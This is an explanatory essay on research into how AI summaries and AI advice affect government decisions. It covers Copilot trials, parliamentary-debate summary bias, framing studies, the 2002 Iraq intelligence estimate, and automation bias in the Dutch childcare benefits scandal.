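The Department for Business and Trade took part in the trial and also ran its own evaluation, with 1,000 Copilot licences. About 70% went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. For one week, participants kept a diary of every task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. If they didn't use the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the analysts counted the time as a loss.

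The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found that Copilot saved a little time on most tasks, and the most on written work. The evaluators found no evidence that this made staff more productive. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement either, but the evaluators interviewed only six of them, and only 32% of participants returned a diary, so the trial can't rule out a real gain. Summarising reports was among the tasks that Copilot sped up most, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*, but quality and accuracy varied a lot from task to task.

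Both trials provide more evidence about time than about accuracy. Participants at Business and Trade reported hallucinations (content the model had made up), and some checked its output more carefully than others. In the larger trial, policy teams said that Copilot performed poorly with nuance and with sources that contained conflicting opinions. Committees and ministers' offices have to condense sources of this kind.

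### A blind comparison with human summarisers

A small Australian trial compared AI summaries with human ones. Its results are mostly of historical interest because it used Llama2-70B, a 2023 model that later models have far surpassed. But its design was better suited to judging written summaries than the designs of the larger British trials.

Amazon Web Services ran the trial in January and February 2024 for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and financial services. The model and ten of the regulator's staff summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, according to Asia Financial's *Humans defeat AI models in document summary test*. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* notes that the staff received instructions similar to the model's prompts. Five other employees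 then scored the summaries without knowing that a machine had written some of them.

In an Australian government trial, human summaries scored 61 points out of 75 and AI summaries scored 35, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024). The gap was small for coherence, where the model scored 10 out of 15 and people scored 12. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* reports that the model scored only 5 out of 15 for finding recommendations about conflicts of interest. The AI summaries read well enough but missed much of what the regulator needed. Assessors thought they could create extra work, since someone would have to check them against the original.

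Joe Longo, chair of the regulator that ordered the test, told senators that the AI summaries were bland but not misleading. However, Amazon wrote in its draft report that some of them contained misleading information. Such mistakes are easy to overlook in bland text.

The testers had spent only one week tuning the model and its prompts, and five documents are a very small sample. The 35 points are not a sound basis for judging a chatbot in 2026. Repeating the test with current models would cost little, though, and a ministry would learn more from it than from another survey about minutes saved.

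### Why similarity scores miss a reversed position

Human assessors are slow, so researchers usually use software to score how closely a summary resembles its source. ROUGE, an older method, counts shared words and phrases. BERTScore, a newer one, represents each word as numbers that reflect its meaning in context, matches it with the closest word in the other text and averages the similarities.

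ROUGE and BERTScore can both rate a summary that gets a debate badly wrong above a correct one that uses different words. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, show this with a made-up debate about office food. John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste and Ringo would prefer pastries. A summary that swaps John's and Paul's views keeps nearly all the right words, so its BERTScore barely falls. Its ROUGE score drops by about a third, but a correct summary in different words drops much further, from 0.86 to 0.07. Leaving out a caveat may also lower a summary's score very little. "The scheme cut hospital admissions" closely resembles "the scheme cut hospital admissions in one small town", but a health minister who read only the first version might spend a lot of money on the scheme as a result.

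The researchers' solution is to score each speaker separately:

1. A model summarises the debate.
2. A second model, Qwen3, reads only the summary and writes down what it attributes to a particular speaker.
3. BERTScore compares this reconstruction with what the speaker actually said.
4. The researchers repeat this for every speech and compare the scores by speaking order, language and party.

The score drops sharply when the summary omits a speech, because there is nothing to reconstruct it from. If the summary attributes Paul's opinion to John, the reconstruction doesn't match John's speech. The table shows BERTScores for the office food debate.

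| Summary | Whole summary | Speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Faithful but reworded | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The reworded version has the lowest whole-summary score, although it is the only accurate one of the bottom three. Scoring speaker by speaker puts it ahead of the two inaccurate summaries, but only by 0.05 or 0.06. The method is therefore better for comparing groups of speakers across many debates than for deciding whether a single summary is safe to use.

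The second model could also make mistakes. Three people checked its reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate. Scores changed little when the researchers used other models for this step.

### Who goes missing from a debate

Cunningham and colleagues applied this method to 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006. They chose old debates because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations. Five models wrote the summaries: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and two much smaller models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma3. Each model summarised both the English translation and the original-language version of every debate in four ways, producing 2,000 summaries in total.

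The study separates two kinds of error. Inclusion bias is the systematic omission of some speakers, groups or findings from a summary. It results in low recall, because the summary covers little of the speech. Misattributed or invented content results in low precision, because the speech doesn't support the summary's claims about it.

Speaking order had the largest effect. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's scores,

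ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + bx + cx²,

where *s* is the expected score and *x* is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 for the start to 1 for the end. For Claude Sonnet 4, *a* is −0.174, *b* is −4.410 and *c* is 3.311. At the middle of the debate, where *x* is 0.5, the right-hand side comes to −1.55, which corresponds to a score of 0.17. The table gives scores worked out in this way from the study's coefficients, for summaries that a model wrote in one pass.

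| Model | Start of debate | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The drop in the middle is a known weakness of language models, which tend to make less use of material in the middle of a long text. With Sonnet, moving from the start of a debate to the middle cut a speaker's score by more than half. The two small models left out many mid-debate speakers altogether. GPT-5 showed only a mild decline, so the problem isn't inevitable.

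In many parliaments, ministers and party spokespeople open a debate and backbenchers follow. A summary that covers later speeches less would therefore tend to leave out backbenchers, who already have the least power. A human clerk might also favour the opening speeches, which seems reasonable because those speakers often set out the main positions. The study has no human summaries for comparison, so it can't show whether the models are worse than a clerk.

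Both Claude models also represented speakers from left-of-centre groups better, even after the researchers allowed for speaking order. The difference was in recall, meaning the summaries kept more of what these speakers had said. The summaries were more likely to omit conservative members' arguments than to attribute to them things they had not said. Omissions are harder to spot, because checking each sentence of a summary against the record does not reveal them.

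The party gap may come from the models' training or from differences in how the groups speak. If members of one group make more concrete proposals, a fair summariser might keep more of their speeches. The regression adjusted for when someone spoke, but not for how concrete the speech was.

Speakers of languages other than English also scored lower, most clearly in the two Claude models. This result is the hardest of the three to interpret. The gap remained when the models worked from the official English translations, so it can't come only from the models' difficulty with the original languages. The official translations, which often went through a third language, may have lost some meaning. The scoring software may also work less well in small languages, and the sample contained few speeches in them.

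### Summarising each speech first

Instructing the models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference to the speaking-order gap in any of them. With GPT-5, the instruction lowered scores overall. By the study's coefficients, the score for a speaker in the middle of a debate fell from 0.42 to about 0.28.

Changing the procedure helped. In the most effective version, the model first summarised each speech separately, wherever it came in the debate, under fixed headings: the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals. It then combined all the positions into one summary, all the arguments into another and so on, and finally merged these into a summary of the whole debate.

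| Model | Start of debate | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma3 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The speaking-order gap shrank in all five models, but partly because scores for the first speakers fell. Sonnet's score for them dropped from 0.46 to 0.38, while its score for speakers in the middle rose from 0.17 to 0.26. A summary has limited room, so giving more of it to one speaker usually means giving less to another.

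The intermediate step of combining positions and arguments seems to be essential. When the models went straight from speech summaries to a debate summary, the gap did not change significantly for the Claude models, while Phi-4 and Gemma3 favoured the last speakers even more strongly than before. An office that summarises individual speeches but skips the intermediate step may end up with a different bias.

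The party and language gaps remained. In Phi-4, the advantage of left-of-centre speakers became visible only after the new procedure had reduced the speaking-order gap, because the model had previously left out too many speakers from every party. An office that fixes the most obvious bias should therefore check again for others.

A summary can also attribute the right position to a speaker but omit the reason for it. A member who opposes a pesticide ban because farmers have no substitute yet might support it with a two-year delay, but a summary that records only "opposes the ban" leaves this out. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure such losses. For each proposal under debate, the method checks whether a summary preserves the reasoning that speakers gave for or against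 it. This is closer to what a legislator needs from a summary than resemblance to the original text. The paper demonstrates the method on AI summaries of European Parliament debates.

### Findings that lose their limits

Officials also use AI to summarize research, where the usual danger is that the summary overgeneralizes a narrow finding. A study might show that a training course raised the earnings of single parents in one city. If the AI summarizes this as "training raises earnings", a minister may fund training for everyone.

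Researchers compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals. The summaries came from ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B. Most models made broader claims than the texts supported, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73% of cases.

The researchers also compared AI summaries with human ones and found that the odds of a summary containing a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for AI (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). In terms of probability, that would mean about 35% of AI summaries contained one if 10% of human summaries did, or about 68% if 30% of human summaries did. Even at the low end of the confidence interval, the difference is large enough to matter to anyone who makes policy from research summaries.

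All the models named above are now well behind the best available, so these percentages don't describe the chatbots that officials use in late 2026. But the problem may remain, since newer models in the test tended to overgeneralise more than older ones. A likely reason is that developers train models partly on people's preferences, and people prefer clear, confident answers. The researchers suggest lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its wording varies, and testing models specifically for this error before relying on them.

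### Accurate summaries with a slant

A summary can also keep the facts but change the framing, which is how an event is interpreted for the reader, for instance through the choice of what to stress or whom to blame. One human summary of a BBC article reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A model's summary of the same article described a growing scandal over meat products.

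Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured how often this happens in 15,499 one-sentence news summaries from 27 AI systems. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert also labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert when in doubt, so that the researchers could correct for the models' mistakes. When the models voted "framed", the experts agreed 77.8% of the time. When the models voted "not framed", the experts still found framing in 16.3% of cases. If the models label 60 summaries out of 100 as framed, the corrected estimate is therefore

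0.60 × 77.8% + 0.40 × 16.3% = 53%.

People framed about 53% of their summaries of political news, and nearly all the more capable models exceeded that rate. On health and science, people framed 31% of summaries, and many of the larger models framed more. Since journalists often slant their summaries too, a minister who goes back from a chatbot to a human briefing will still encounter framing.

The benchmark is a limited guide to government work. The systems it tested range from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, all now old, and its one-sentence summaries leave little room for balance. It also measures only whether a summary is framed, not whether the frame favours one party or policy. This difference matters in a briefing, where a slant towards drama would be a nuisance but a consistent slant towards one side could change what a reader decides.

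Models trained further on BBC summaries produced summaries with significantly less framing than the same models without this training. A ministry might get a similar benefit by training a model on its own best briefing notes, though the model would probably also learn any slant in those notes.

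## How reading a summary changes the decision

A summary that drops a caveat does little harm if the reader would have made the same decision anyway. To measure how much AI summaries matter, researchers have to compare decisions made after reading a summary with decisions made after reading the source. They have done this with shoppers and with AI models. The best-documented government case dates from 2002, when people wrote all the summaries.

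### The Iraq estimate and its shorter versions

In September 2002, as the Bush administration argued for war with Iraq, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. These estimates give the joint view of the US intelligence agencies. If an agency disagrees with a major conclusion, the estimate includes its dissent (National Journal, 2006). Estimates often take months, but the agencies finished this one in weeks because Congress was due to vote on the war in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

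The agencies' findings circulated in four forms:

- The full classified estimate ran to about 90 pages, with its dissents and qualifications.
- A five-page summary of the estimate, also classified, gave its key judgments.
- A one-page President's Summary went to the White House. Intelligence staff routinely write one for every estimate, and President Bush and his advisers also received the full text, according to a 2004 news report that Global Policy Forum reposted.
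- An unclassified "white paper" was the public's only look at the intelligence. The CIA released it on 4 October, days after Congress received the classified estimate, as Priest (2004), in *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data*, reported.

The white paper was only partly drawn from the estimate. Officials had started it in May 2002 for the National Security Council and later merged it with declassified parts of the estimate. The table compares some of the wording.

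| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Chemical weapons production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun" making four named agents again | Baghdad "has begun" production again, "probably including" the same four |
| Chemical stocks | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons", with no mention of the lack of information |
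| Drones | Probably for biological weapons, with an Air Force dissent in a footnote | No Air Force dissent |
| Delivery of biological weapons | By bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives | The same list, plus "potentially against the U.S. homeland" |

The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) found that the white paper on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction dropped "we judge" and "we assess" from five key findings. The white paper also omitted the dissents of the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau, and used phrases such as "most analysts assess" where whole agencies disagreed. It left out a box listing the agencies' level of confidence in each judgment, where they had expressed low confidence in their ability to assess when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda.

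Most of the changes pointed towards greater danger, but the Carnegie Endowment lists several cuts that made the white paper less alarming. These included the upper figure of 500 tons and a claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, therefore overstated the pattern when he said that all the changes pointed towards greater danger.

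Intelligence officials told the committee's staff that they had removed "we" "purely for stylistic reasons", because the white paper was supposed to speak for the whole government. If that is true, a stylistic edit made assessments read as facts. An official who asks a chatbot to make a briefing crisper could unintentionally get the same result. Nobody could tell the committee who had added the words about the US homeland.

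### Who read the full estimate

The Senate authorised the Iraq war by 77 votes to 23 on 11 October 2002. Congressional aides who guarded the classified copies of the intelligence estimate on Iraq told the Washington Post in 2004 that no more than six senators had read past its five-page summary. In The Hill's 2007 survey, *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 senators said they had read the whole estimate before voting, and the offices of 38 said the senators had not. Jackson, in *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, suspects that the 22 is inflated, since by then it was embarrassing to admit not having read the estimate. Even if the 22 is accurate, at least three-quarters of the Senate voted without reading the estimate in full or never said that they had read it.

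Senators could read the estimate at two secure locations in the Capitol during the ten days before the vote, according to The American Spectator's *Intelligence Failure*. At two minutes a page, its 92 pages would take about three hours to read. Most senators could have found that time for a decision about war, but they had other long documents to read and could not know in advance that this one would be worth reading in full.

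Not reading everything is also defensible. Fox News' *Iraq Intelligence Not High on Lawmakers' Reading Lists* quotes Bob Barr, a former congressman known for scrutinising the full text of bills, as saying that members are paid "to have a good staff to read and prepare you". This works less well for classified documents, because aides need the right security clearance to read them.

A bipartisan presidential commission later suggested that the estimate's length was a problem. At about 90 pages, it was almost twice as long as usual, which encouraged readers to stop after the key judgments. The commission added that such a thick document appears to contain a lot of evidence, which may make people more willing to trust the summary alone. An official who receives a one-page AI summary with 900 pages attached could make the same mistake.

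### What a full reading could have changed

Congress may have gone to war because senators read the summary rather than the whole estimate. Senator Bob Graham, who then chaired the Intelligence Committee, urged colleagues to read all of it. He found it "pocked with dissent" and said that reading it led him to vote against the war. John McLaughlin, then acting director of central intelligence, said in 2004 that a complete reading would have turned up "ample material for serious debate".

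But other senators who read the estimate voted for the war. Daily Kos, a partisan blog, reports that Rockefeller was one of them and that the 22 senators in The Hill's survey were 14 Democrats and eight Republicans. Only one Republican senator voted against the war, so at least seven of the 22 must have supported it. Senators also decided for themselves whether to read the estimate, and those with doubts may have been more likely to read it. The readers' votes therefore can't show how the other senators would have voted if they had read it.

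The full estimate was also wrong, which is the larger problem. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the estimate's main judgments were "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, called them "unreasonable and largely unsupported by the available evidence", according to the National Security Archive. A senator who read all 92 pages would have learned what the agencies believed and where they disagreed, but could not have checked the raw reports.

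A full reading could have helped a lot with the nuclear claims, but would have helped less with the biological and chemical ones. The Energy Department's experts thought that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets, and the State Department's analysts called the reports of uranium purchases in Africa "highly dubious". Yet even these analysts saw at least a limited nuclear effort, and the other agencies had "moderate confidence" that Iraq would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009. The estimate also stated that Iraq had mobile factories for biological agents, but the committee later found that most of the intelligence behind this came from unreliable defectors. Similarly, analysts had inferred a growing chemical stockpile partly from tanker trucks, which could also have been there to fight fires.

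Because Vice President Cheney would have broken a tie in favor of the resolution, 28 of its 77 supporters would have had to switch to defeat it. Cheney had said publicly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons before the estimate existed, and Kerr notes that it is unclear how much the estimate influenced the administration, if at all. Reading the full estimate might well have changed some votes and the tone of the debate, but there is little reason to think it would have changed the outcome.

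### The President's Daily Brief

The same presidential commission looked at the President's Daily Brief, a set of short classified articles for the president and a few senior officials. It saw only a limited selection of articles on Iraq's weapons, but concluded that the brief had probably conveyed more certainty than the evidence justified.

Some articles did not indicate the uncertainty behind their judgments, and some headlines were more alarming than the text. Other articles attributed a claim to several sources when it rested heavily on one. Analysts used information from a known fabricator months after colleagues had warned about him.

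The commission also described a feedback loop. When one official asked a follow-up question, the answer often came back as another article in the same format, which other readers of the brief also saw. A stream of articles prompted by one person's curiosity could then make their subject seem more important. Reading the brief every day may also have made its claims feel more certain. A chatbot that writes a minister's morning briefing and remembers earlier questions could create a similar loop, and would do so faster.

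### Shoppers and AI summaries

Political votes have too many causes for anyone to isolate the effect of a summary. Experiments can isolate it by giving different people different texts about the same thing.

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) gave 70 people either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or AI summaries of those reviews. People who read a summary said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the original. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, though the paper describes it as "32% more likely".

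UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains that the researchers deliberately chose summaries with extreme changes in framing. In their reply to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues specify that the model had turned neutral or negative reviews into positive summaries. The result therefore shows how a seriously misleading summary can affect a reader, rather than how an average one does.

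The models changed the sentiment of a text in about 26% of cases. If each of those changes made readers 32 points more likely to buy, and the other summaries had no effect, the average increase across all summaries would be about 8 points. The true average is probably lower, because some changes go the other way and most are less extreme. All the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the study had no human summaries for comparison.

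The participants also said they would pay 4.5% more after reading a misleading summary, a much smaller change than the one in how many would buy. A summary may change a yes-or-no choice more easily than it changes how much people think something is worth. This would matter in a legislature, where most decisions end in a yes-or-no vote.

### When readers see both the summary and the source

Officials sometimes read a summary and then look at part of the original. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this order of reading with 278 Americans and four products from Amazon: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags.

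1. Participants read the seller's description and rated the product on a five-point scale.
2. They read either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and rated it again.
3. They read whichever of the two they hadn't seen and gave a final rating.

The researchers edited Amazon's AI summaries by hand into positive and negative versions that covered the same features. The table shows how much the positive version raised people's opinion of the product and how much the negative version lowered it. These figures are calculated from the study's coefficients for a participant with an average earlier rating.

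| Summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |

Both versions had roughly twice the effect when people read them first. Negative summaries influenced people much more than positive ones. This may partly be a ceiling effect, since people who had just read the seller's description may already have liked the product and had little room to like it more.

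When the summary and the reviews disagreed, the reviews moved opinions about twice as far as the summary did. This suggests that people correct a misleading summary once they see the source. But the source here was four short reviews on the same screen. Someone with a 900-page file will read only parts of it, and may choose those parts because the summary mentioned them.

Participants consistently judged the reviews more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced their ratings more. An official who says "I only use the summary to get oriented" may be sincere and still underestimate its effect.

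Summaries can also influence people without telling them anything new. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested AI summaries built only from the headlines and snippets on a page of mock search results. People who saw a summary above the results formed different attitudes from people who saw the results alone, although both groups spent about the same time reading. The likely causes are emphasis and repetition, which a check for factual errors would not detect.

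### Financial reports with an AI model as the decider

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested how summaries of longer, more technical documents affect judgments. They used two AI models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, and no human investors. The documents were 300 management discussions of results from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. The models judged whether the outlook for a company's shares was good, neutral or bad, first from the full document and then from a summary about 4% as long.

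A model can reach different decisions when it reads the same text twice, so the researchers also had each model reread the originals. The difference between the two columns below roughly measures the effect of the summary itself.

| Document | Decision changed after a summary | Decision changed after rereading the original |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly filings | 31.5% | 7.0% |
| Investor calls | 24.9% | 5.7% |

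Summaries change decisions partly because they leave out context. Facts that put a headline number in context, such as a comparison or an offsetting cost, made up 25% of the filings but only 9% of the summaries. When the researchers put the missing context back, 37% of the changed decisions on filings returned to the original decision. Adding the same number of random or routine facts instead reversed only 16 to 19%, so extra length alone doesn't explain the reversals.

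The decision also depended on which model wrote the summary. In one call, Lockheed Martin's managers said they couldn't yet put a number on the opportunity from Golden Dome, a US missile-defence programme, and couldn't rule out further losses on older contracts. Two models' summaries treated these warnings differently. Across all the documents, summaries from two models led to the same decision only about 75% of the time. A ministry that switches chatbot suppliers might therefore get different advice from the same file.

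Telling the summarising model to keep caveats and comparisons reduced the share of changed decisions from 31.5% to 21.2% for filings, but only from 24.9% to 22.1% for calls. Summarising a document in separate chunks made almost no difference for filings and made results worse for calls. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) found a more complete loss in a study of 12 firms, again with a model making the decisions. When the model worked from its own section-by-section notes, a disclosure that should have affected its decision had no measurable effect, even when the document fit in one section. Summarising speeches one by one gave fairer coverage of European Parliament debates, but these results suggest that fairer coverage doesn't guarantee that the important point will still affect the final decision.

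A decision changed by a summary isn't necessarily worse, since the decision based on the full document may have been wrong. Lee and colleagues tested this in a commercial product that forecasts share prices. Ordinary summaries made its forecasts about an eighth less accurate than the full documents did, as measured by the correlation between predicted and actual returns. When an AI agent instead checked competing summaries against the source and chose the best, the forecasts were 8.3% more accurate than those based on the full documents. A good summary can therefore improve a decision by removing distractions, as research on information overload would predict.

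### Whether reading more protects against wording

A programme that saves 200 of 600 people is the same as one that lets 400 die, but people are more likely to choose it when they are told that 200 will be saved. Psychologists call this a framing effect. If it mainly affects people who know little else about the options, reading more should weaken the effect.

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) asked 198 Penn State students to choose between a safe option and a gamble in four scenarios. Two scenarios described the safe option by what it would save and two by what it would lose. Before each choice, students could open at most four of seven cards with details such as cost, timing and side effects.

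| Cards opened | Chose the safe option, "saved" wording | Chose the safe option, "lost" wording | Gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 69% | 49% | 19 points (8 to 30) |
| 2 or 3 | 66% | 70% | −4 points (−18 to 12) |
| 4 | 67% | 61% | 6 points (−6 to 17) |

This table does not show that opening two cards removes the framing effect. The students chose how many cards to open, so those who opened more may have been more careful to begin with. They also all saw the "saved" scenarios before the "lost" ones, and the two sets covered different topics. Students opened fewer cards in the "lost" scenarios, perhaps because they were tired or bored by then. The ranges for two or more cards are also wide enough to include a sizeable gap.

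The researchers also tested six AI models, setting the maximum number of cards themselves. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so even where the gap shrank, the models may have been responding to new reasons for caution rather than paying less attention to the wording. None of the six is close to the best models of late 2026, but the variation between them is a reason to test any model an office plans to use.

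### From shoppers and students to officials

None of these experiments tested legislators, ministers or officials. The human participants were shoppers making imaginary purchases and students facing invented emergencies. The financial studies used models, so they provide little direct evidence of how human investors would behave, and even less of how a finance minister would.

Officials may be harder to sway than shoppers. They often know the subject, have a public position on it and work with colleagues who will object to a misleading brief. A senator who has campaigned for a pipeline for ten years won't change sides because a summary has a gloomy tone. Experience also improved accuracy in the accounting experiments on information overload.

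On the other hand, officials are less likely to see the source. The shoppers who corrected a misleading summary had the reviews in front of them, while most senators in 2002 never opened the full estimate. A summary can also reach the decision-maker through several people. An aide might write a memo based on it, an adviser might shorten the memo, and the minister might hear only two sentences. Doubts can be lost along the way. The State Department's doubts about uranium were in the October 2002 estimate but missing from some later intelligence reports, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's own weapons declaration that December.

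The experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect, but not to its size. The 32-point difference among shoppers shouldn't be used to forecast how parliaments will vote. AI summaries probably have the most influence on technical decisions that attract little attention, such as an exemption in a fisheries regulation, where the minister has no prior view and nobody else in the room has read the file.

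## When officials follow or reject AI advice

AI tools also recommend what to do, such as rejecting a claim or funding a programme. An official can go wrong by following bad advice or ignoring good advice. Experiments have found both errors, sometimes in the same people, and researchers disagree about which governments should worry about more.

### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the system missed

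Researchers divide automation bias into commission errors (acting on wrong advice) and omission errors (missing what the system did not flag). A lawyer who would normally find five legal risks in a bill makes an omission error by stopping at the four a chatbot listed.

Researchers measure commission errors by giving people wrong advice together with evidence that it is wrong, and counting how many follow the advice. They measure omission errors by planting a problem that the system doesn't flag and counting how many people miss it. People also make mistakes without any system, so both tests need a comparison group that works unaided.

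Researchers first studied automation bias in aviation, medicine and the armed forces. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. A pilot whose autopilot almost never fails has good reason to look at something else, and an official with 900 pages to read has the same reason to stop checking an AI tool that is usually right.

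Military accidents have involved both too much trust in automated systems and too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two Patriot missile accidents that killed three people in 2003. Faults in the missile's automated tracking and identification contributed, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as a civilian airliner.

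The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias with AI as well, including in medical diagnosis. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is, so results from cockpits and hospitals may not carry over to a ministry.

### Choosing which teacher to dismiss

The best-known tests in public administration come from the Netherlands. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked people to imagine that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and others that consultants had, and they told everyone that it was 95% accurate.

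The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the evaluation. If people defer to machines more than to experts, more of them should dismiss the low-scoring teacher when they think the score comes from an algorithm than when they think it comes from an expert.

| Participants | Date | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
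|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens were a reasonable group to test because Dutch school boards include volunteers such as parents. The differences among citizens were small enough to be chance, but civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants.

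These results are good evidence that people didn't trust the score more because it came from an algorithm, but weaker evidence that they used it well. About nine in ten participants rejected a score they had been told was 95% accurate. If it was, many of them dismissed the wrong teacher, which looks more like algorithm aversion than healthy independence. But they may have had good reason to prefer the judgment of someone who knew the teachers. The scenario has no right answer, so it can't show which it was.

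### Scores that match a stereotype

Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it agrees with what the decision-maker already believes. To test for it, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave a low-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or "El Amrani", a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. If adherence is selective, participants prejudiced against that group should find the low score more convincing when the teacher is named El Amrani.

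Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent in the second experiment, 12.3% dismissed the low-scoring teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.6% dismissed the one with the Dutch name. The evidence for this gap is modest, because the difference is statistically significant only if one assumes in advance that any effect would go against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (p = 0.042, or 0.083 without that assumption).

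The algorithm didn't make the prejudice worse. When participants thought the score came from an algorithm, the name made a difference of one percentage point (11.6% against 10.6%), compared with almost seven when they thought it came from consultants (12.9% against 6.2%). That contrast could also be due to chance, so it doesn't show that algorithms reduce discrimination.

The civil servants showed the reverse pattern. Only 5.0% dismissed the low-scoring teacher with the Moroccan name, compared with 8.3% for the Dutch name.

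### The childcare benefits scandal

The civil servants answered the survey a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal that closely resembled the experiment. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to flag high-risk applications for childcare benefits, and nationality was one of its criteria. Officials then checked the flagged applications by hand, sometimes after asking the applicants for more information.

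The authorities wrongly accused many families of fraud and ordered them to repay sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Many of the families had dual nationality, and the national data protection authority said those targeted were largely of Moroccan, Turkish and Dutch Antillean origin. Some families went bankrupt, and others developed mental health problems or broke up. A parliamentary report in December 2020 called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in mid-January 2021.

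Governments often promise that a human will check what an algorithm produces. In this case humans did check, but the data protection authority ruled that their investigations were discriminatory too. A human check works only if the checker is willing and able to disagree with the algorithm.

A third of the civil servants in the experiment mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and warier of algorithms. Their data give some support to the claim about wariness. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance.

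The reversal on ethnicity is harder to explain. The civil servants may have learned from the scandal, or they may have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey from a panel with links to the government. Professional training may also have contributed, though other studies have found discrimination among trained officials. Nobody ran the same experiment on civil servants before the scandal, so these explanations can't be separated. Even if the scandal changed their behaviour, the effect may have worn off since.

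### Police officers and advice they already agreed with

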